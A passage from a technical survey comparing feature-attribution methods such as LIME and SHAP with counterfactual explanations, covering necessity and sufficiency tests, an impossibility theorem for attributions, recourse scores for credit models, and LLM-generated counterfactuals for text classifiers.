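LendingClub has a dominant feature, the loan grade, which the company assigns on a seven-level scale. LIME ranked grade first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. When the search needed only one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature alone almost always produced it. Even here, sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE.

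Mothilal and Tan conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. However, higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, except for LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income (usually education). The ranking was therefore mostly right, even though few features could reverse a prediction alone.

### What these percentages depend on

Comparing a single feature with all the features outside the top three is unfair to the single feature. Suppose a refused applicant needs four more points, the top-ranked feature can add at most three, and each of the 17 features outside the top three can add at most one. Even though the ranking is correct, changing the top feature alone can't reverse the decision, but changing any four of the 17 can. Mothilal and Tan also let the search change all of the top three together, although this still compares three features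 with 17. Necessity rose but stayed below 100% when they requested more than one counterfactual.

The number of counterfactuals requested affects measured necessity because they must all be different. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce at most one of eight requested counterfactuals. Its measured necessity can't exceed 12.5%, even if changing it always reverses the prediction. Loan grade has six other values, so its limit is 75%. This explains part of the fall in necessity that Mothilal and Tan saw as they requested more counterfactuals, but not the low figures for a single counterfactual.

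The sufficiency test is much stricter than the definition. In the lender's model, keeping x₁ preserves acceptance in half of all contexts, but x₁ would score zero because a search can easily find eight values of x₂ below 0.5. Even a feature that preserved the prediction in 99% of contexts could score zero if the search found its examples in the other 1%. The near-zero scores therefore show that no single top feature guarantees the prediction, but not how often one preserves it.

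A weak search distorts the score in the opposite direction. Wachter and colleagues' search does not reward variety and often failed to find several different counterfactuals on LendingClub, which made the fixed features look more sufficient than they did with DiCE.

### How DiCE's diversity changes the ranking

If one counterfactual changes a dominant feature, DiCE's diversity term makes the next more likely to change a different one. As the number of counterfactuals grows, the changes therefore spread over more features, including ones with small attribution weights. On German-Credit, the correlation between how often DiCE changed each feature and the feature's LIME or SHAP weight was below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals, and it sometimes became negative as the number grew.

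Counts from the search of Wachter and colleagues correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP, and less with DiCE's counts. The disagreement on German-Credit is therefore partly between two counterfactual methods. Reducing the weight on DiCE's diversity term to a quarter of its default barely changed the counts (correlations were above 0.96), but Mothilal and Tan did not report setting the weight to zero.

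The 98% figure from the start of this section is suspicious for the same reason. If the same two features rank first for nearly every borrower, the ranking probably reflects how DiCE measures distance and diversity more than the 200 separate predictions.

### A hospital model with 222 features

Mothilal and Tan also explained a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted. The network uses 13 triage measurements, 9 demographic features and 200 yes-or-no features for complaints such as chest pain. DiCE's counts ranked the triage measurements first, LIME the complaints, and SHAP the demographic features. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero.

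An auditor's conclusion about fairness could depend on the explanation method. DiCE found counterfactuals that changed demographic features, so the model's predictions can depend on those features. An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that they matter little.

SHAP's baseline may explain its low weights for complaints. Mothilal and Tan used the median of each feature as the baseline on the other datasets. If they did so here, nearly every complaint had a baseline of "no", since any given complaint is absent in most patients. A patient without chest pain then matches the baseline, and chest pain gets a weight of zero. DiCE can still test whether adding chest pain changes the prediction.

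LIME's ranking also failed on necessity, because changing its third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse's overall judgement of how urgent the case is. When Mothilal and Tan requested eight counterfactuals per patient from DiCE, it found all eight for only 53 of the 200 patients.

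### Later tests of necessity and sufficiency

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, object that the earlier test looked at only the top three features and used only the standard sampling. They compared complete rankings with necessity and sufficiency scores for a linear classifier on three medical datasets, and varied which samples the explainers used. The rank correlations below are averaged over the kinds of sampling, with necessity before the slash and sufficiency after it.

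| Method | Heart disease | Cervical cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
| DiCE | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

SHAP has the highest numbers before the slash on all three datasets, whereas DiCE should have them if counterfactuals were the better guide to necessity. But a linear classifier is a poor test for a difference, because a feature that moves the score a lot tends to be both necessary and sufficient.

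Sampling made a large difference. SHAP and DiCE did best with samples that changed few features and that the model assigned to the opposite class. LIME did best with equal numbers from both classes. Compared with the standard versions, the best sampling raised the correlations by about 30% for SHAP, 33% for LIME and 150% for DiCE.

*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa et al., 2025) tested LIME and SHAP on four classifiers that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. SHAP's rankings followed sufficiency for all four, but for two of them, the feature that both LIME and SHAP ranked second was more necessary than the one they ranked first. This is some support for the link between SHAP and sufficiency, but those two classifiers are not independent, because one is a voting ensemble in which the other has five of the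 seven votes. The scores were also averaged over the whole dataset, so a feature that was decisive at one site could still have a low score.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two scores, necessity and sufficiency, to language models' explanations of their own decisions. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families matched clients with financial advisors or rated the risk of prompts, and named the three factors that influenced them most. On average, a model's ranking correlated with necessity at 0.35 in the advisor task and 0.43 in the prompt task, and with sufficiency at 0.35 and 0.58.

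The necessity and sufficiency rankings also differed from each other. For advisors, their correlation was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so no single ranking could have matched both. Necessity also depended heavily on what replaced the factor. In the prompt task, the top-ranked factor had a necessity of 0.71 when Pawar and colleagues replaced it with something very different, but 0.31 when they substituted another example of the same risk.

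### Counterfactuals as SHAP's baseline

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) try to combine the two kinds of explanation in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*. They keep SHAP's calculation but replace the usual baseline with a set of counterfactuals for the applicant, which in their experiments are the 100 most similar people in the training data who got the other decision. The weights then explain why the model refused this applicant but accepted similar people.

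Suppose a linear credit score rises by 2 points per $1,000 of income and by half a point per month of credit history. An applicant earns $40,000 and has 24 months of history.

| Baseline | Average income | Average history | Weight of income | Weight of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | $70,000 | 120 months | −60 | −48 |
| Similar accepted applicants | $42,000 | 40 months | −4 | −8 |

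Income matters more in the first comparison and credit history in the second. Both are accurate descriptions of the same model.

A weight doesn't show which way to change a feature, so the method adds an arrow that points from the applicant's value towards the average of the counterfactuals. Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who changed only their highest-weighted features, in the direction of the arrows, until the decision changed. On all three datasets, the change needed was smaller with their method than with ordinary SHAP more often than it was larger.

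Part of this advantage may come from the directions each method used. The new method used separate directions for each applicant, while ordinary SHAP had to use one set for everyone, based on correlations in the training data. Giving both methods the same directions would have isolated the effect of the baseline.

### When counting changes gives Shapley values

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that counting changes can give exactly the same numbers as SHAP. Four conditions together are enough:

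- SHAP's baseline is the same set of counterfactuals.
- SHAP uses the model's yes-or-no decision, not its probability.
- Each counterfactual divides one point equally among the features it changes, so that c changed features get 1/c each.
- Every counterfactual is as sparse as possible, meaning that undoing any of its changes restores the original decision.

When the c features changed by a counterfactual return to the applicant's original values one at a time in random order, the first one restored brings back the original decision and the others make no difference. Each feature is equally likely to be first, so its Shapley value is 1/c.

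The paper extends the result to other ways of dividing credit, including Banzhaf values. With three changed features, though, each Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the result holds for them only after they are rescaled to add up to 1.

An example from the paper shows why sparsity matters. A model outputs 1 if x₁ is on and either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄ are on. It ignores x₅ and x₆. All six features start on, and a counterfactual switches off the first five, although switching off x₁ alone would change the output.

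| Feature | Shapley value, this counterfactual | Divided count, this counterfactual | Either score, three sparse counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 7/12 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 3/12 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| x₃ | 1/12 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₄ | 1/12 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| x₅ | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting gives x₅ as much credit as x₁, though the model ignores x₅. The last column uses the three sparse counterfactuals, which switch off x₁ alone, x₂ and x₃, or x₂ and x₄. (The paper lists {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄} instead. These are the smallest sets that preserve the output when kept, and switching off either one changes more features than necessary.) In that column the two scores agree, but they still depend on which counterfactuals go into the set. If the set contained only the counterfactual that switches off x₁, x₁ would get all the credit.

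Albini and colleagues measured the effect of each condition on 1,000 explanations from each of three datasets. Dividing the points hardly changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Removing unnecessary changes from the counterfactuals had a much larger effect. Their counterfactuals were real people from the data, who usually differ from the applicant in many ways that don't matter to the model. The rankings before and after removing these changes had correlations of 0.03 to 0.77 for counting and 0.43 to 0.84 for SHAP.

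This suggests another reason for the disagreement on German-Credit. DiCE resets only small changes to continuous features, so its counts may include larger changes that had no effect on the prediction.

### Counterfactuals from attribution rankings

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) build counterfactuals from feature attributions in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*. Their methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, rank the features by LIME or SHAP weight, then remove the highest-ranked one, the highest two, and so on until the predicted class changes. The resulting counterfactual is valid even if the weights are inaccurate, because the methods check the model's prediction after each removal.

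They compared these methods with SEDC, Martens and Provost's search method for explaining how documents are classified, which repeatedly expands the most promising set of removals. The 13 datasets contained text or records of behaviour, such as the films a person had watched. A method succeeded if it changed the predicted class by removing fewer than 30 features.

| Type of model | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
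|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Nonlinear | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

SEDC performed worst on nonlinear models for which removing any single feature had no effect. The simplest example is "A OR B" when both are present. In such cases SEDC has to choose its first feature at random, and it stopped after 50 steps. LIME and SHAP remove many features at once, so their samples include cases in which both A and B are missing. On Facebook data with a nonlinear model, SEDC succeeded for 70% of inputs and LIME-C for 94%.

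Sampling noise can still cause failures. With 5,000 perturbations, SHAP-C explained only 75% of the nonlinear model's predictions on a fraud dataset, because all the weights were zero for the rest. With 7,000, it explained up to 100%.

Neither new method guarantees a minimal counterfactual, because a highly ranked feature stays in the set even if removing it was unnecessary. Putting the removed features back one at a time, and leaving each one in place if the class change persists, would eliminate much of this excess and take one query per feature.

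### One network for both

In *FIMAP*, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues train a neural network to output a small change to the input that reverses a model's prediction. The size of each feature's change also serves as its attribution weight. Training needs gradients, which a black-box model doesn't provide, so they train a second network to imitate the model and use the second network's gradients.

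On artificial data with two features, FIMAP's changes pointed in nearly the same direction as LIME's weights once the sign was reversed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. We would expect this if the decision boundary is nearly straight close to each input, because the shortest path to the boundary then meets it at a right angle, and the weights of a linear surrogate point along the same line. After 54 seconds of training, FIMAP produced 2,000 explanations in about 0.01 seconds, while LIME took 214 seconds.

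The results were worse on Adult-Income, which mixes numbers and categories. The imitation's prediction differed from the original model's on 12% of inputs, and 15% of the changes did not produce the opposite class. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also had to choose how heavily to penalize a change of category relative to a change in age, and this choice affects which features appear in the explanation.

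In one example from the FIMAP paper, the model predicts that a woman earns at most $50,000. FIMAP changes the prediction to above $50,000 by making her a man, adding about eight years to her age and cutting her education from nine years to five. The paper suggests that correlations between features in the model may have caused the cut in education. If the size of that cut were used as an attribution weight, education would look important to the prediction, but the example doesn't show whether the prediction would have changed without the cut.

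## Can attributions predict what a change will do?

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and outputs f(x) = 2x − x². The output is 0.75 for an input of 1.5 and 0 for a baseline of 0. Any attribution whose weights must add up to f(1.5) − f(0) therefore gives x a weight of +0.75. Someone who concludes that increasing x from 1.5 would raise the output will be wrong, because the output peaks at x = 1 and falls after that.

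The weight is a correct comparison, since moving from 0 to 1.5 really does add 0.75. But a model that rises everywhere can get the same weight:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 1.6 | SHAP weight at 1.5 | Slope at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − x² | 0 | 0.75 | 0.64 | +0.75 | −1 |
| x/2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

Integrated Gradients also gives +0.75 for both. The plain gradient gives the slope, and so does SmoothGrad for these two models. LIME gives +0.75 (ignoring the penalty) with an on/off feature and a baseline of 0, but roughly the slope if it perturbs the feature's value around 1.5.

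(Weights can have a confusing sign even in a linear model. For the model 2x at x = −1, the weight is −2, although raising x raises the output. A reader can correct for this by noticing that the input is below the baseline. No such correction works for 2x − x² at 1.5.)

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

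- Completeness. The weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method can explain each function separately, so a feature's weight comes only from its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Gradients, SmoothGrad and the usual form of LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

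Now imagine a test that takes the attribution weights and outputs "rises" or "falls", depending on what the model should do when a feature increases slightly. The test may know the input and the baseline, but its only information about the model is the weights. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of outputting "rises" for any model that rises, and its specificity is its lowest chance of outputting "falls" for any model that falls. The theorem is that

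sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A biased coin that lands on "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. In the worst case, then, no test based on these weights does better than random guessing.

The result also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood of the input that the question is about, and that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in a given way inside that neighbourhood and vary freely outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

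### How the proof works

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value we like. Here is how that works for 2x − x², with a neighbourhood from 1.4 to 1.6:

1. Add the term k · max(0, 1.4 − x) to the model. This term is zero everywhere above 1.4, so the model still falls in exactly the same way around 1.5. At the baseline of 0, it adds 1.4k to the output.
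2. By completeness, the weight is now 0.75 − 1.4k. Setting k to about 2.68 gives a weight of −3, and other values of k give any other weight.
3. Do the same to the rising model x/2. Its weight is also 0.75 − 1.4k, so it can have any weight too.
4. For a model with many features, add up one such function per feature. By linearity we can adjust each feature's weight separately, so two models can have identical lists of weights even though one rises with income and the other falls.
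5. A test that sees only the weights has to treat these two models alike. If it outputs "rises" with probability q for that list, its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

A single unit of a common kind of neural network computes the added term, so the bent models are not unusual. If the baseline is a distribution of values instead of a single value, the term changes the average output over the baseline, but the rest of the argument is the same.

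The proof works only if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. If the baseline were 1.6 instead of 0, changing the model's output for inputs below 1.4 would not affect the weight.

### From the worst case to ordinary models

One bad pair of models is enough to prove a worst-case theorem, but a lender's model may be very different from both. How often a weight has the wrong sign in practice depends on which models are likely.

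With a baseline of 0 and a positive input, the weight and the slope of a quadratic ax + bx² have opposite signs at most 11% of the time if a and b are independent and normally distributed around zero. That is a high error rate for someone deciding what to change, but far better than guessing.

Experiments with trained networks give more direct evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on two tasks: algorithmic recourse, which asks whether changing a feature would improve the outcome, and identifying spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images.

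So complete methods also fail on models that weren't contrived. The image results show that even methods the theorem doesn't cover can fail. A gradient is exact for an infinitely small change, but a network's slope may be quite different a short distance away.

### Simple models and extra knowledge

The theorem doesn't apply if we know that the model is simple. For a linear model, dividing a feature's SHAP weight by its distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out how simple a model must be for different kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, to be informative.

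They start from the set of all models that the user considers possible. The prediction for one input narrows this set, and the explanation may narrow it further. They call an explanation informative if the models that remain can produce fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample of inputs than the prediction alone would allow. Their main results, for tabular data, are:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
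|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slope | A function with limited slope whose slope also changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is only valid | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual proven to be the closest | None of the classes above | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

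A limit on how fast the slope changes also limits the error of a prediction made from the gradient. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, the gradient predicts the effect of a change of size t to within βt²/2. For 2x − x², β is 2. The gradient predicts that raising x from 1.5 to 1.6 will lower the output by 0.10. The output actually falls by 0.11, so the error is 0.01, the largest the formula allows.

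An ordinary counterfactual does poorly in the table because it fixes the class at only one extra point. A deep tree can put that point in its own tiny leaf and predict any class around it. A provably closest counterfactual also guarantees that every closer input keeps the original class, so it gives information about a whole region. Günther and colleagues write that practical searches never have this guarantee, but the exact solvers described earlier do provide it, though only for small networks.

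The negative results for gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations, because a flexible enough model can match each one with a change confined to a tiny area.

Correlated features cause a separate problem for SHAP. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, much like the two ends of an applicant's FICO range. Ordinary SHAP evaluates the model on inputs where the two features differ, so the weights depend on outputs for inputs that never occur. Two models can therefore give the same output on every real input but have different SHAP weights. In this setting, SHAP is uninformative even for simple functions that are constant on the squares of a grid.

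In these results, a user may rule out a model only if the explanation strictly contradicts it, and the paper leaves probabilistic arguments for later. Real training rarely produces a model with a leaf that contains only one applicant, so a counterfactual is usually still some evidence about similar applicants.

The definition also undervalues counterfactuals for recourse. It gives no weight to knowing the output at the exact point a counterfactual describes, because a random sample has no chance of hitting that point. But an applicant who intends to make exactly that change cares about that point more than any other.

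### Informative weights can still mislead

Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. A model with only two on/off features shows how large the gap can be:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 |
| off | on | 0 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | off | 4 |

Suppose features A and B are both on, and each is on half the time in the baseline. Switching A off changes the output from 1 to 0, while switching B off leaves it at 1. Yet A has a SHAP weight of 0 and B has a weight of −0.5.

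The weight for A is zero because two effects cancel. When B is still unknown, learning that A is on lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1. When B is known to be on, learning that A is on raises the average from 0.5 to 1. This model is a decision tree of depth two, well within the class for which SHAP is informative. The weights rule out many other trees, but they point to the wrong feature for predicting what a single change would do.

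*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples in which a relevant feature gets a SHAP score of zero. One is a regression model with two real-valued features. The model's output can change only at a limited rate, so this kind of smoothness doesn't prevent the problem.

### What SHAP is for

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions can be interpreted only in light of the assumptions behind them, such as the reference values and the perturbation distribution, and that studies should report these. On this view, +0.75 correctly describes how an input of 1.5 compares with one of 0, and the mistake is using it for something else.

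This reply is mathematically correct, but it does not help people who are given the weights without being told what question they answer. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), US lenders typically choose the reasons in their letters to refused applicants by taking the features with the highest scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME. These letters are partly meant to help applicants get a better decision next time.

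Completeness becomes an advantage when the baseline is the counterfactual we care about. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the difference in model output between an input and its counterfactual among the features, considering only the region between the two. If only one feature changes, its weight is simply the effect of that change, which is −0.11 for going from 1.5 to 1.6. If several features change, the weights add up to the effect of making all the changes together. They can still mispredict the effect of making only some of them, for the same reason that the Shapley weight for credit utilisation was wrong by a factor of two.

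### Asking the model directly

One query to the model is enough to find out what happens when x rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model repeatedly, and they prove that this can succeed where complete and linear attributions fail.

Asking about a range of changes takes more queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random changes to one feature are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, what share of the possible changes would lower the output. Ten features would take 7,380 queries if each estimate had its own 95% guarantee, and more if a single 95% guarantee had to cover all ten at once.

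A counterfactual search also queries the model directly, but it returns only one of the changes it tried. Cheon and colleagues instead give each feature a responsiveness score, which is the proportion of allowed changes to that feature that lead to the desired decision. This score is very close to the necessity score from the previous section, restricted to changes that a person could make.

In their example, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor, and the model refuses them:

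| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two loans | Approved |
| One loan | Refused |
| No loans | Approved |
| Three loans, with a guarantor | Approved |

The number of loans scores 2/3, the guarantor scores 1, and age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it. The counterfactual "with two loans, the model would have approved" is valid, but it does not show that paying off a second loan leads to another refusal.

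Experts write the rules that define which changes are allowed. For example, applicants can't choose to change their age, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and any increase in the length of an applicant's account history must also increase their age. The software computes the reachable inputs once and can then query any model on them.

Cheon and colleagues also show a real failure of SHAP. An XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) refused credit to a person in the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Each of the four features with the largest SHAP scores was either one the person couldn't change, such as age, or one they could change without affecting the decision. The only two features that could lead to approval, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, were not among those four.

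In a smaller example, a model approves only applicants who are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. Of the 160 people in its data, 40 meet both conditions. For an applicant over 60 with low savings, the SHAP weights are −0.125 for age and −0.125 for savings. A letter based on these weights would list both reasons equally, but this applicant could not get approved by saving more. Both responsiveness scores are zero, so the lender can see that no single change will work.

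Every feature can have a score of zero either because no change would alter the decision or because two features must change at once. For example, if an applicant could be approved only with both a higher income and a longer credit history, each of those features would have a score of zero. A counterfactual search could find that combination.

The scores also depend on the limits someone sets. In the example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant earning £30,000 needed £45,000 to be approved. If the model also approves every higher income and the allowed raises take income up to £60,000, half of them work and the score is 0.5. If they take it up to £1 million, the score is 0.98, although the applicant's position is the same.

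### A test with simulated and real users

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people predict if a model's output would increase when a given feature increased. Before recruiting anyone, they trained a separate machine-learning model to make this prediction from the information a person would see, to find out whether that information was enough.

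They used artificial functions of two features, shaped like a saddle:

y = 30 ± [(x₁ − c₁)² − (x₂ − c₂)²]

The centre (c₁, c₂) and the sign were random, and the question was about x₂. With the plus sign, the output rises with x₂ up to c₂ and then falls. The minus sign reverses this. Each question used a different function and a separate model trained on 5,000 points, so nobody could learn the answers by memorising one curve.

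Each of the four groups had 20 people from Amazon's crowdworking site. Everyone answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The third explanation in the table, GAM, is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Information given | Simulated user, 4 training examples | Simulated user, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
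| LIME | 92.9% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 56.0% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 52.1% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

People with LIME did significantly better than each of the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Results with LIME also varied more between people. Chen and colleagues think many, but not all, of the people with LIME learned to use it.

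The task suits LIME extremely well, because the functions are smooth, have no noise and use only two features. It is almost the worst possible task for SHAP, because the answer depends entirely on which side of the peak x₂ lies, and SHAP's weight for x₂ depends only on the distance from the peak. If the baseline is the training data, the exact weight with the plus sign is 8.3 − (x₂ − c₂)².

SHAP does give a good indication of whether the curve is a hill or a valley. Combined with the position of x₂, this helps a little, because on a hill, for instance, a low x₂ is more likely to be on the rising side. The best use of that information gives an accuracy of about 62%, close to the 64.9% that the simulated user reached. The study therefore clearly demonstrates the theorem's mechanism, but it can't show how often SHAP would mislead people about an ordinary credit model.

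Another task supports the argument that SHAP has a different purpose. People looked at explanations of 1,000 predictions at a time and judged whether the training data contained an error, in which an average age had replaced the real age of some high earners. SHAP users scored 67.4%, LIME users 48.0%, and people who saw only the predictions 40.7%.

Chen and colleagues left counterfactual explanations out of the saddle test. A counterfactual may change any set of features, so it might leave x₂ alone and be irrelevant. It might instead raise x₂ but also change x₁, and the output could fall because of x₁ even though raising x₂ alone would increase it. Anyone who can choose the changed input would do better to query the model with a higher x₂.

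### Using counterfactuals to check a surrogate

LIME's surrogates may still be too inaccurate to predict how large a change must be to flip a prediction, even though LIME succeeds with saddles. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measure this error with a method called CLEAR, which finds the real change that flips a prediction, calculates the change that the surrogate would predict, and reports the difference.

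1. For each feature, move its value away from the original in regular steps, keep the other features fixed, and query the model until the class changes. The size of this change is the true flip distance.
2. Generate 50,000 artificial inputs and select about 200 of them near the original, spread evenly between the classes so that they cover the area up to and just past the decision boundary.
3. Fit a regression to these inputs and force it to match the model exactly at the original input. The regression may include squares and interactions between features.
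4. Solve the regression equation for the value of each feature at which the class should change.
5. Subtract the true flip distance. White and d'Avila Garcez call the absolute difference the counterfactual fidelity error.

In their example, a neural network gives a patient a 69% probability of diabetes. With blood pressure fixed at the patient's value, the regression's score is

−0.04 + 1.73 · glucose − 0.31 · glucose²

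where a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. (The paper prints the last term with a plus sign in one place, but only the minus sign gives 69%.) The patient's glucose is 0.537 on a standardised scale, and the regression puts the boundary at 0.025, a change of −0.512. The search on the network itself found that the change had to be −0.557, so the error is 0.045.

White and d'Avila Garcez then counted how many of these errors were below 0.25 for 100 test inputs from each of five datasets. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

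| | Adult | Iris | Diabetes | Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR, flip points not used in fitting | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, flip points used in fitting | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

In the last row, CLEAR adds the flip points to the regression's data with ten times the normal weight and then measures the error at those same points. The regression should do well on points it was fitted to, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, CLEAR is still at least two and a half times as accurate as LIME, though it misses the threshold for most of the flip points on the credit data.

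LIME's errors were hard to detect from the usual measures of fit. On the credit data, its surrogates had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 and gave the right class for over 94% of the inputs, but their estimate of the model's probability at the explained input was off by 8 percentage points. If the model's probability is 40% and the surrogate's estimate is 48%, the surrogate is two points from the 50% boundary, while the model is ten points away. Even with exactly the right slope, the surrogate would then predict only a fifth of the change needed to reach the boundary.

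CLEAR's own surrogates had the same problem when White and d'Avila Garcez did not force them through the original input. In one experiment on the Adult data, the average adjusted R² was 0.97 and 98% of the classifications were right, but only 59% of the flip distances were accurate to within 0.25.

LIME was not designed to predict flip distances, so White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that the comparison is unfair. They reply that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, a requirement they take from the philosopher James Woodward. By the same standard, they consider a counterfactual insufficient on its own. Telling a rejected applicant that he would have got his loan with a salary of $35,000 instead of $32,000 doesn't explain what each feature contributed to his score, or reveal that, say, years of employment matter only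 for people earning less than $34,000. CLEAR therefore reports the flip points with the regression equation and its errors.

The check covers only changes to one feature at a time, and a search in regular steps can miss a narrow region where the class changes. Explaining 100 inputs took between 40 and 80 minutes on a desktop computer. If a lender wants to know only whether a particular raise would be enough, querying the model once is faster and gives the model's exact answer.

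## Attributions and counterfactuals for language models

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and one review reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." LIME estimates how much "rude" matters to the prediction by deleting it in some of its perturbations. Even when LIME deletes no other word, the result contains "but waiter", which no customer would write. The restaurant's owner would probably also prefer to know how much the service mattered, and a customer can give an opinion of the service in one word or three paragraphs. The useful features of text are often concepts like this, which don't correspond to any fixed set of words.

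Counterfactuals have a different problem, because a small change to a text is hard to define. Changing "The food is not good" to "The food is now good" alters one letter but reverses the meaning. "I hated the meal" and "The meal was dreadful" mean much the same but share only two words. Exhaustive search also quickly becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 50-word review has 2.5 million single-word replacements and about three trillion two-word ones.

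Queries are also expensive when f is a large language model. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) estimate that LIME or SHAP needs 100 to 1,000 calls per explained output. Researchers have therefore tried having language models write the changed texts or the whole explanation.

### Rewriting one concept

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to change one concept in a text and keep the others fixed. For the review above, changing the service gives "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." They ran both versions through the model they wanted to explain. The difference between the two outputs estimates the effect of service on this prediction, and the average difference over many reviews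 estimates its effect on the model's predictions in general.

Keeping the other concepts fixed matters because concepts occur together. Suppose a model's rating is

3 + food + 0.25 · service + 0.5 · ambiance

where each concept is +1 if the review praises it and −1 if the review criticises it. Changing service from bad to good raises the rating by 0.5, and the same change in ambiance raises it by 1. Now suppose that 90% of reviews have the same opinion of food and service, while ambiance is unrelated to either. The model will rate reviews that praise the service 2.1 points higher, on average, than reviews that criticise it, because most of them praise the food as well. For ambiance the difference is 1. Someone who only compares existing reviews would conclude that service matters more to the model than ambiance, which is wrong.

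### Order-faithfulness

Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it never makes this kind of mistake on average. For any two interventions C₁ and C₂, such as "service from bad to good" and "ambiance from bad to good", the method's scores S must satisfy

E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when effect(C₁) > effect(C₂)

The effect of an intervention is the model's average output if every text had the new value of the concept, minus its average output if every text had the old one. Order-faithfulness doesn't require the scores to equal these effects or be proportional to them. It compares signed effects, so a change that lowers the rating by 2 points ranks below a change that does nothing. Gat and colleagues consider order-faithfulness necessary for faithfulness, but not a full definition of it.

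Their theorem has two parts. The first is that approximated counterfactual methods are always order-faithful. A rewrite x̃ counts as an approximated counterfactual if

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

where x* is the text that would really have resulted from changing the concept. The errors cancel in the average, so the expected score equals the effect itself and the order must be right. This is a statement about expected scores, and a small sample of reviews can still give the wrong order.

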